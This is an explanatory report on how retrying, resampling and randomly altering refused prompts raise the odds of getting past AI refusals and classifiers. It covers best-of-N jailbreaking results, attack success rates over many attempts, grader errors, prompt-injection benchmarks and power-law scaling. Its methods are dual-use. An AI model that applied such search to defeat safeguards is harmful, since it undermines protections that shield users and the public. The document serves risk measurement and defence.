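# Repeated sampling and persistent rewording as weak optimization pressure on AI safeguards

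## What does it mean to retry or reword a refused request?

Developers of AI chatbots train their models to decline requests for harmful content, and many add further layers that screen the prompt, the response or the account behind it. Each of these layers is a safeguard. Safeguards on present systems sometimes fail, and part of that failure is random. A system that declines a request once may grant it on a later try, because every response involves chance and small differences in wording can change the outcome. Repeating a request is therefore a crude search for a failure, even when the person has no skill at attacking AI systems and perhaps no wish to. Researchers study how fast the chance of a harmful answer grows with the number of tries, and how estimates of an AI system's risk should count the people who keep trying.

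Suppose a person asks a chatbot for something its provider forbids it to supply, and the chatbot refuses. The prompt and the response together are one attempt. The simplest second attempt is resampling, in which the person sends the identical prompt in a new conversation and gets a new response. Because the input is the same, any difference in outcome comes from randomness in the system's output.

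Alternatively, a script could use random augmentation, which changes the surface form of the prompt at random while leaving the request recognizable. Chance then affects both the alteration and the response, but nothing learned from the first refusal guides the choice of alteration. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2024 and earlier and attributed the effect of random augmentation to the added variation in the input combined with the randomness of the output.

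A person can also restate the request in other words or give another purpose for it. The person chooses the new words deliberately, usually after reading the refusal, so the choice is hardly random to them. An analyst modeling thousands of such people can still treat it as random, because the analyst cannot predict which words a given user will pick. Unlike resampling, rewording can also change what is being requested. If the new request asks for less than the original, or for something else, an answer to it does not count as a success on the original request.

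### How a model draws its response

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns those scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the response is complete.

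Temperature is the setting that controls how random the pick is. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before it forms the probabilities. With z for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A low T widens the gaps between scores, so the likeliest token wins almost every time. A high T narrows them.

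A toy case shows how much the temperature, T, can matter. Suppose a response could begin in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and one to an answer, and at T = 1 the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the refusal. Dividing the scores by T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 they become 9,801 to 1, and at T = 2 they fall to about 10 to 1, which gives the answer a chance of roughly 9%. These figures are not estimates for real responses, which involve hundreds of draws from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and can open like a refusal but still turn into an answer.

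Refusal training acts on the same scores. When a prompt looks harmful, it makes the opening of a refusal much more likely than the opening of an answer, but the model still picks each token by a random draw. A model's refusal is therefore only probable, though often very probable, whereas a fixed rule would give the same result every time.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistent such refusals are. He gave 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, two released in 2024 and two in 2025. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that initialize the random sampling) at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label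 across the 20 runs.

That range overstates the danger somewhat. Many of the label changes were between a flat refusal and a hedged reply, and when Larsen counted hedged replies as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also varied with the subject of the request. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model he examined most closely, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. His results for small open models also may not apply to large commercial ones, which he did not test.

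As expected, responses were less consistent at the higher temperature. When only the seed varied, an average of 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, although the toy case would suggest that compliance rises with temperature. His tentative explanation is that sampling at higher temperatures produces more incoherent text, which fails to engage with the request. Testers should therefore measure predictability and compliance separately.

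Some results changed between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the likeliest token. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%, probably because of small rounding differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic. Part of the 7.8% is also measurement error, since the labeling model gave different labels to identical Qwen responses for nine requests.

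Developers cannot always turn the randomness down, either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* release notes (2026) state in the May 28 entry that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error when a developer sets any temperature other than the default. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message showing the same restriction, with 1 as the only accepted value. On models like these, a person retrying a request cannot increase the randomness, nor can a tester remove it to get more consistent results.

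This is a problem for the common practice of testing a model with one prompt and one response. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of OpenAI's now superseded GPT-4 series, points out that a tester who calls a model safe after a single refusal assumes that a slightly different phrasing would also have been refused. Larsen's results raise a similar doubt about whether the identical phrasing would be refused again.

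### What can stop a request

The refusals discussed so far are text that the model writes. Commercial services can also stop a request in other ways, and these respond differently to a second attempt. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* separates refusals in the model's own words from cases where a classifier intervenes and from errors caused by input that fails validation. A classifier is a separate program that reads a prompt or a response and estimates whether it breaks a policy. When one of Anthropic's classifiers cuts off a response, the developer receives a special code and the policy area concerned. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model runs separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity.

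Resending a refused prompt achieves little against a classifier that reads only the prompt, because it will normally return the same verdict, whereas a classifier that reads the response receives new text each time. Anthropic tells developers that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal, as one would expect if most of these verdicts are stable. However, "usually" is compatible with a success rate of one in twenty or one in ten thousand, and those rates imply very different levels of risk.

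Action against an account is based on the person's record over time. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk, according to *safety checks*, its page for developers who build on its models. An organization that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user of another company's product if the developer attaches a stable identifier to each user. A help page for the newer GPT-5.6 models describes a milder measure, in which a high volume of apparently risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger additional checks on every request from the account for a time, whatever the subject. A tenth attempt may therefore face more scrutiny than the first, and new risky activity extends the period of additional checks.

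Some retries also change the model. Anthropic lets developers automatically send a declined request to another Claude model, and OpenAI sometimes offers to run a delayed request on a faster, less capable model. The second model has its own chance of refusing, so this differs from resampling in the sense used above.

According to the same OpenAI page, changing the wording of a request does not change whether it is allowed. This is surely right as a statement of policy, since the rule covers the request under any phrasing. But the programs that enforce the policy have error rates, and one of them can misclassify the request when it is reworded.

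### From one attempt to many

The single-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given request gets the withheld content. It depends on the request, the model, the other safeguards in place and what the tester counts as getting the content. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unchanged requests 100 times each to Llama 2, a model from 2023, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse). All 50 succeeded at least once when success meant only the absence of stock refusal phrases, but only half did when another model judged whether the response was specific and convincing.

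Once p is settled, the arithmetic for repeated attempts at one request is short, so long as the attempts are independent and p stays the same throughout. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p. The chance that two in a row fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. Whatever is left over is the chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, the chance of ten straight failures is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 10%. That chance reaches one half after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100. It is still below 100% even though a hundred attempts yield one success on average, because some series of a hundred contain two or three successes, so others must contain none.

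With a safeguard ten times as good (p = 0.1%), the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%, and it takes 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. The number of attempts needed to reach a given chance is roughly inversely proportional to p. As long as p is above zero and the attempts remain independent, that chance still approaches certainty as attempts accumulate, so whether anyone is likely to succeed depends on how many times people actually try.

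Testers usually study a set of requests and summarize the results with the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@N ignores how many responses were harmful, so a model that refuses 99 of every 100 attempts could have an ASR@100 of 100%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) builds on a common formal version, in which each request has its own probability p that an attempt succeeds and, given that p, the attempts are independent. ASR@N is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests, which follows the curve for a single request only if every request has the same p.

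### What independence means

Two attempts are independent if knowing the outcome of the first doesn't help you predict the second, as with rolls of a die. Whether attempts on an AI system are independent greatly affects the chance that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. For example, two services might each give out forbidden content on 1% of first attempts. In the first service, every attempt has a new 1% chance of success. In the second, the outcome is fixed at random for each pair of user and request, so 1% of pairs always succeed and the other 99% never do. After 100 attempts at the same request, a user of the first service has a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once, while a user of the second still has a 1% chance. A test with one attempt per request would not distinguish the two services.

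Resampling in fresh conversations comes close to the first service, since each response is a new draw from the same probabilities. Real systems can differ from this in several ways. An account under extra checks is less likely to succeed than it was before, and a refusal that stays in the conversation becomes part of the input to the next response. Outcomes can also be correlated without one affecting the next. If requests differ in p, a refusal is some evidence that this request is one of the hard ones, so it predicts further refusals without causing them. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own use of the formula, which may not describe requests of differing difficulty or attacks that adapt as they go.

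The same question arises between safeguards. Suppose that a model's refusal training fails on 1 attempt in 100 and that a classifier reading the output misses 1 harmful response in 100. Someone who multiplies these rates in a risk model gets a combined rate of 1 in 10,000, but is assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that the classifier does as well on responses that got past the refusal training as on harmful responses in general. If whatever confuses the model also confuses the classifier, the classifier's miss rate on those responses could be far above 1 in 100. In the worst case, it misses all of them and the combined rate is 1 in 100. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one harmful response gets through is about 1% at the lower combined rate and 63% at the higher one.

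An analyst can treat a person who keeps asking as a source of random events or as an opponent. On the first view, the analyst can estimate p and the number of attempts people make, then apply the formula, as an engineer does with component failures. On the second, the user learns from each refusal and chooses a better next attempt, so p rises and the formula gives too low an answer. Somebody who rewords a refused request out of irritation or curiosity fits neither description well. Such a user has no attack skill and may intend no harm, but persistence can still have some of the effect of an attack, and the term "quasi-adversarial user" reflects that possibility. The size of the effect depends on whether a typical rewording is more likely to succeed than resubmitting the original prompt, and on how often people try again.

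## How far does random retrying get, and why is it called weak optimization?

Retries are easiest to study with a script, which can send thousands of attempts at one request without basing any of them on an earlier response. In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues ran such a script on eight models of that year, in an experiment that several later studies build on. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, leaving out those for copyrighted text. For each request, the script made random changes to the prompt's characters, sent the result to the model at temperature 1 and had another model grade the response. It stopped at the first response graded harmful, or after 10,000 attempts. The researchers then read every flagged output and discarded the false alarms.

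Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful content for 0.6% of requests (one in 159) when each was sent once in its plain wording. With randomly altered prompts, at least one attempt succeeded for 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% and 89% at the same counts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% with a single plain attempt per request to 50% at 10,000. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the two Gemini models. With 7,200 attempts per request, randomly altered images succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 87% for altered text.

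A success at N = 10,000 means that one of up to 10,000 responses contained information relevant to the request. The researchers counted incomplete information as a success, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive. They also switched off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, so the results are mainly about refusal training. A service that watches for repeated violations might close a customer's account long before attempt 10,000.

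The researchers estimated the figures for smaller N by reshuffling the recorded outcomes for each request and averaging over 100 orderings. Their description implies that each record ended at its first success, so reshuffling could only move that success earlier. If so, a request that really took 1,000 attempts would count as a success at N = 100 in about a tenth of the orderings. The 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts may therefore be somewhat too high, but the 78% at 10,000 is unaffected.

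### Altered prompts and plain ones

The researchers also sent each plain request 500 times. After that many attempts, altered prompts had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain resampling, depending on the model. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered prompts succeeded on 24% of requests and plain resampling on about 7%. The paper reports 56% for altered prompts on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these numbers are probably swapped. Interpolating between each model's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts, along the kind of curve the researchers fitted, gives about 69% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude. If the numbers were swapped, plain resampling succeeded on roughly 19% of requests to GPT-4o and only 2.5% of those to Claude.

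At temperature 0, plain resampling gained almost nothing from 500 attempts because the responses hardly varied. Altered prompts still worked, though their success rate was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1. The random changes to the input evidently supply most of the variation that random token sampling would otherwise provide.

A prompt that had worked once usually failed when the researchers sent it again. They repeated successful prompts 100 times each and got harmful content about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. For text alone the rate was about 30%, ranging from 15% on the Gemini models to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, a repeated prompt tended to consistently work or consistently fail.

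The prompts that succeeded must have been much better than the average altered prompt, or have belonged to much easier requests. If every altered prompt had a 20% chance of success, 20 attempts would be enough for about 99% of requests, but the actual curves rise far more slowly. If the altered versions of a request have different chances p of success, the expected repeat rate of a version that has succeeded once is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p. This equals the ordinary success rate if all versions are equally good, and 100% if each version either always works or never does. A repeat rate of 20% or 30% lies between these extremes, so the wording and the random draw both contributed.

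Among the prompts that worked, the researchers found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the request. The models also could not distinguish successful prompts from unsuccessful ones when shown lists of both. So someone running the script would have learned little from its successes about what to try next.

### Plain resampling on small open models

Larsen kept the wording fixed in his study of four small open models, so his data also bear on plain resampling. Of 3,504 combinations of a request and a model, 454 produced compliance in at least one of 20 runs. Larsen calls these prompts "exploitable" and reports that 69% of them yield compliance within five queries. That is about 313 combinations, or 9% of the total.

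Even the 9% is weak evidence about persistence. Larsen's median expected number of queries for the 454 requests was two, which corresponds to a model that complies half the time, so many of these requests met little resistance. Larsen broke down the results for Llama 3.1 8B by subject, and requests for copyrighted text had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. Hughes and colleagues had excluded that subject. Twenty runs also often miss rare failures. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has an 82% chance of never succeeding in 20 runs, which would leave it out of the 454.

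Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because the majority label among three matched the majority among all 20 runs about 95% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. This is reasonable for measuring how a model typically behaves, but it doesn't help much in assessing retries, where one success is enough. If a request succeeds on 5% of attempts, its majority label is a refusal, and three samples include a success only 14% of the time.

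### Grading errors over many attempts

ASR@N counts any attempt that the grader calls harmful, including those it gets wrong. Suppose a judge (the model or program that grades responses) flags 0.1% of harmless responses by mistake. This hardly matters for a single attempt. But take a request on which the model never produces anything harmful, and make 1,000 attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

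1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Because the judge sometimes mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones, a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on about 100 of 159 requests, and on practically all of them at 10,000 attempts per request. To keep these false failures below 1% of requests at 10,000 attempts, the judge could misjudge no more than about one harmless response in a million. To confirm that error rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need the judge to assess about three million harmless responses without a single error.

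Graders also miss harmful responses, but repetition makes these errors less important. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses turns a p of 1% into an apparent 0.5%, which is a large error at one attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, it will still flag at least one harmful response 99% of the time. With m for the miss rate and f for the rate of false alarms, the chance that one attempt ends in a flag is

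p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

When p is much smaller than f, most flags are false. If p is 0.01% and f is 0.1%, about ten in eleven flags are false, even if the judge catches every real success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* treats each attempt as a fresh draw of prompt, response and verdict together. This simplifies the mathematics, but the resulting p includes the judge's mistakes.

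The 63% figure assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge may instead misread one kind of reply every time, which concentrates the false alarms on the same few requests and lowers the total. Similarly, making 1,000 attempts instead of one does not reduce the problem of misses that recur for the same reason.

Larsen had two judges label the same responses from two of his models. Of the 30,453 responses that one judge labeled as refusals, the other labeled 940, or 3.1%, as full compliance. That is about thirty times the 0.1% in the example, although it isn't a false alarm rate, since either judge could have been right.

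Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, tested the effect of the judge's randomness. They obtained ten verdicts for each successful attack prompt and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Compared with a single verdict, this cut measured success by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared with the judge at temperature 0, so they attribute it entirely to the judge's randomness and conclude that a single verdict overstates success. A single verdict probably does overstate success, but requiring ten unanimous verdicts is very strict. A judge that recognizes a truly harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so some of the lost successes may have been real. The test set was also small, with ten prompts in the one comparison for which they report the number.

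Hughes and colleagues had people read flagged responses to catch false alarms. Before a run could stop, simple filters rejected flagged responses that were very short or merely restated the request. The stopping rule then left at most one flagged response per request, few enough for people to check. When that response was a false alarm, the request counted as a failed attack, even though a later attempt might have succeeded. The researchers think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high N. The final percentages may therefore be too low for some models, but this is better than counting false alarms as successful attacks, which could give a model that never fails a 63% failure rate.

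### Where current models stand

Repeated random attempts are still a useful test on models released after 2024. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* tested random augmentation and a more elaborate attack on GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. The more elaborate attack did better on the first attempt, but random augmentation had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks or models based on single attempts may not hold when more attempts are made.

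Most recent figures on attack success by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that an AI system reads while working for someone else. A spring 2026 comparison by the technology site VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported how success rises with the number of attempts, while OpenAI published a single score and Google and Meta did not report such a rise. Anthropic's figures appear in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

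The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at one attempt and within 15. The last column of the table shows the calculated effect of repetition if every test scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent.

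| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In each test, however, repetition raised the attack success rate by less than the simple formula predicts, most likely because some scenarios are much harder than others. Added safeguards lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without the added safeguards.

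Later models do better, at least from some developers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). At the end of 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

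The size of these numbers probably doesn't carry over to a person who repeats a refused request. In prompt injection, the attacker tries to change what the system does for its user, which tests a different part of the model's training. The attackers are also skilled. According to VentureBeat, the 200-attempt campaigns against Claude Opus 4.5 used reinforcement learning, in which the attacking program improves using feedback on its results. Random retrying would presumably do worse.

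For harmful requests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more directly relevant, but its main figures are for one attempt. In late 2026 it listed a 1.4% chance of a break for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan tests with prepared attacks and collects attacks from public competitions, so much of the searching happens before the first counted attempt, and the figures don't show an ordinary person's chance on a first try. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no figures by number of attempts. There seems to be no public curve of success rates from 1 to 100 attempts for refused harmful requests on a leading model of 2026, let alone one for random retrying.

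An average success rate per message can be misleading, as Gray Swan's November 2026 competition suggests. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% produced a break, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any breaks. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance, a participant who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Either most of the participants without a break sent very few messages, or success depended heavily on the participant's skill and choice of target.

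### Selection among N draws

Retrying is optimization in a modest sense, because a person draws several responses and keeps the best, where a response scores 1 if it contains the withheld content and 0 otherwise. There is a firm limit on what unguided retrying can achieve.

Let p be the chance of some outcome on one attempt, such as a harmful answer to a given request. Someone makes N attempts, each of which, taken by itself, has this same chance p. They then keep one response, chosen by any rule they like. The kept response can have the outcome only if at least one of the N responses has it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

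P(the kept response has the outcome) ≤ p + p + … + p = Np.

Random retrying is weak search because it only selects among undirected attempts, so N attempts raise the chance of an outcome by at most a factor of N. This limit holds even if the attempts aren't independent. If they are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np when Np is small. At p = 1% and N = 100, the limit is 100% and the actual chance is about 63%. The same limit applies to the average over a set of requests, so ASR@N can't exceed N times ASR@1.

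Random retrying poses little risk when failures are rare enough. If a request succeeds on one attempt in a million, a person who makes 100 undirected attempts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of success, whatever they do with the responses. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, the same person is more likely than not to succeed. The search is called weak because it multiplies the initial chance of success by at most the number of attempts, but that can be enough when the initial chance is high.

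We can also measure the strength of selection by how much the kept responses differ from ordinary ones. Researchers also use best-of-N selection to improve useful responses, by scoring N of them and keeping the one with the highest score. They commonly measure its effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) over responses drawn from Q, where Q is the distribution of kept responses and P is the distribution of ordinary ones. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

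For best-of-N the divergence has a simple form. Suppose that no two responses have the same score, and let u be the share of ordinary responses that score below a given one. That response is the best of N if the other N − 1 all score below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N positions could hold it, so selection multiplies its chance by N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, log N + (N − 1) × the average of log u. Among the kept responses, u has density N u^(N−1), and the average of log u works out to −1/N. The result is

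log N − (N − 1)/N.

Ties between scores can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound when every score is 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, it gives 1.40 for N = 10 and 8.21 for N = 10,000. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a thousand times as many attempts increase the bound less than sixfold.

This is the usual sense in which best-of-N is weak optimization, but for rare harms the factor of N is a better guide. A divergence of 1.40 would, by itself, allow an outcome's probability to rise from one in a million to about 13% if the change were concentrated on that outcome. Ten undirected attempts cannot concentrate the change that way, so they can raise the probability to one in 100,000 at most.

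### Why altered prompts have a different starting point

The bound compares N attempts with one attempt of the same kind. Random augmentation can therefore succeed more often than the bound for plain resampling allows, because it draws from a different distribution. For each attempt, the script picks a version of the prompt at random and the model responds to it. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the average of the success probabilities for all versions, weighted by how often the script picks each one.

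Suppose a plain request succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Suppose also that 1% of random augmentations produce a version that succeeds 30% of the time, and the rest leave the chance of success unchanged. One augmented attempt then has about a 0.3% chance of success (1% × 30%), 300 times that of the plain request. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% with plain resampling and 26% with random augmentation. The factor-of-N bound holds for both methods, relative to each one's single-attempt chance.

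The same example reproduces the low repeat rate. Nearly every success comes from one of the rare good versions, and sending that version again succeeds only 30% of the time. The 20% to 30% that Hughes and colleagues found would be expected if the script sometimes finds a wording that the model refuses less reliably. Their result doesn't prove this explanation, since differences between requests would also push the repeat rate above the ordinary success rate. But the explanation fits the finding that altered prompts kept their advantage at temperature 0, where plain resampling had almost no variation to work with.

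A risk estimate must therefore use a value of p measured on the kind of retry people actually make. A developer who measures p with the plain wording and multiplies it by N gets a valid upper limit for resampling. That limit could be far too low for people who vary their wording, even if they do so without any skill.

### Directed search

Directed search uses earlier responses to choose better attempts, so the chance of success need not stay at p. If p_i is the chance of success on attempt i, the same argument limits the total to

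p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N.

When attempts are undirected, every term equals the first, and the sum is Np. If feedback raises the later terms, the sum can be many times larger than Np. The bound still holds, but an analyst can no longer calculate it from measurements of first attempts alone.

A combination lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, so thirty random guesses open it about 3% of the time. If each dial clicks at the right digit, thirty turns are always enough, because each dial can be solved separately. The number of tries and the chance of success on the first guess are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the feedback. A partial answer from an AI system, or a refusal that explains what was objectionable, may act a little like the click. A bare refusal that is the same every time gives hardly any information beyond the fact that the attempt failed.

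Safeguards can therefore do much worse against directed search than random retrying would suggest, and results vary widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading models held up under such testing, while the other two failed at a cost of less than $300 each.

The difference also limits what we can conclude from a long series of failures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, commented that 6,000 failed attempts in one case offer no guarantee against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts were independent and of the same kind, we could say with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 0.05% of the time. That would be good evidence that another 100 attempts of the same kind would fail, but a better-designed attempt could have almost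 any success rate.

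## Why does average success follow something like a power law?

If each undirected attempt at a single request succeeds with the same probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average failure rate over a set of requests falls much more slowly. In the 2024 experiment by Hughes and colleagues, 59% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not succeeded after 100 attempts, and 22% had not after 10,000.

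The slower pattern is close to a power law, in which the failure rate after N attempts is proportional to N^(−b) for some exponent b. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten then always divides the failure rate by 10^b. Based on the Claude figures, b is about 0.21, so ten times as many attempts reduce the failure rate by only about 40%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how both patterns can hold in the same data. They plotted the results of Hughes and colleagues separately for each of the 159 requests. The failure rate fell exponentially on every request, yet the average over requests followed a power law for all but one of the models. They found the same contrast in 128 math problems attempted by Pythia, an older family of open models. Independent attempts with a fixed p must produce exponential curves, so what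 remains to be explained is why averaging changes their shape.

### Averaging over easy and hard requests

The explanation is heterogeneity, meaning that p varies from one request to another. Suppose a third of the requests succeed on 10% of attempts, a third on 1% and a third on 0.1%. The average failure rate is 75% after 10 attempts, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. It falls slowly because by the time most requests in one group have succeeded, most in the next group have not. After most of the last group has succeeded, no harder group remains, and the average drops quickly, to about 0.002% by 10,000 attempts. A fourth group with p = 0.01% would extend the slow decline to about ten times as many attempts.

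A real set of requests has many values of p. Let f(p) be their density, so that f(p) dp is the share of requests whose p lies in a narrow interval of width dp. The average failure rate after N attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is almost 1 when p is far below 1/N and almost 0 when p is far above it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/N, so does the failure rate.

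To get the exact exponent, suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) when p is near zero, for some constants C and b. Substituting u = Np in the integral gives

C N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) N^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result and, under mild conditions, its converse, that an average following a power law with exponent b requires a density that behaves like p^(b−1) near zero.

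The exponent b measures how common very hard requests are. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is constant, b is 1, and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(N + 1). When b is below 1, the density rises as p approaches zero, so very hard requests are more common and the average failure rate falls more slowly. If every request has a p above some positive minimum, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, as in the example with three groups.

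That is how Schaeffer and colleagues explain the exception, Llama 3 8B, on which the failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the set contained no tail of requests with p close to zero. The mathematics is sound, but the data are less clear. Hughes and colleagues reported that the Llama 3 curve flattened at high N after they discarded false alarms, so the apparent lack of a tail may depend on which responses one counts as successes.

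### The Beta model

The theorem concerns only large N and the hardest requests. To predict success after 10 or 50 attempts, an analyst has to assume something about the whole spread of p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

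The parameter α controls how many requests have a p near zero, and a large β makes high values of p rare. The average of p is α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives an exact failure rate of

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

which for large N is approximately

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

This is a power law with exponent α, as the theorem requires. The approximation is poor for the first few attempts, so the table uses the exact formula, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the paper uses in its simulations. These give an average p of 9.1%. The last column gives the average p of the requests that have not yet succeeded.

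| Attempts | Success with Beta-distributed p | Success if every request had p = 9.1% | Average p of the remaining requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% | 0.04% |

An analyst who measures an average success rate of 9.1% on single attempts and uses that average as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N would expect practically every request to succeed within 100 attempts, but 26% would not. The easy requests supply most of the average, but they succeed early and add no new successes afterwards. The error is worst for the hardest requests, which are often the ones a developer cares about most. In this example, about 12% of requests have a p below 0.1%, and 100 attempts at such a request have at most about a 10% chance of producing a success.

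Reaching 90% success takes about 1,200 attempts per request, and reaching 95% takes about 6,600, because halving the failure rate requires 2^(1/0.4), or nearly six, times as many attempts.

Differences in α can change which of two models looks safer as the number of attempts grows. With random augmentation and the more lenient of the paper's two judges, the fitted values are α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for GPT-4.1-mini, and α = 0.81 and β = 14.31 for Llama 3.1 8B. These imply an average single-attempt success rate of 15% on GPT-4.1-mini and 5% on Llama. After 1,000 attempts, the measured success rate was 92.6% on GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% on Llama. Under the stricter judge, the rates after 1,000 attempts were almost equal, at 88.6% on GPT-4.1-mini and 88.0% on Llama. The paper's formula implies that success grows slowly when α is small, although the paper says at one point that risk grows rapidly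 in that case.

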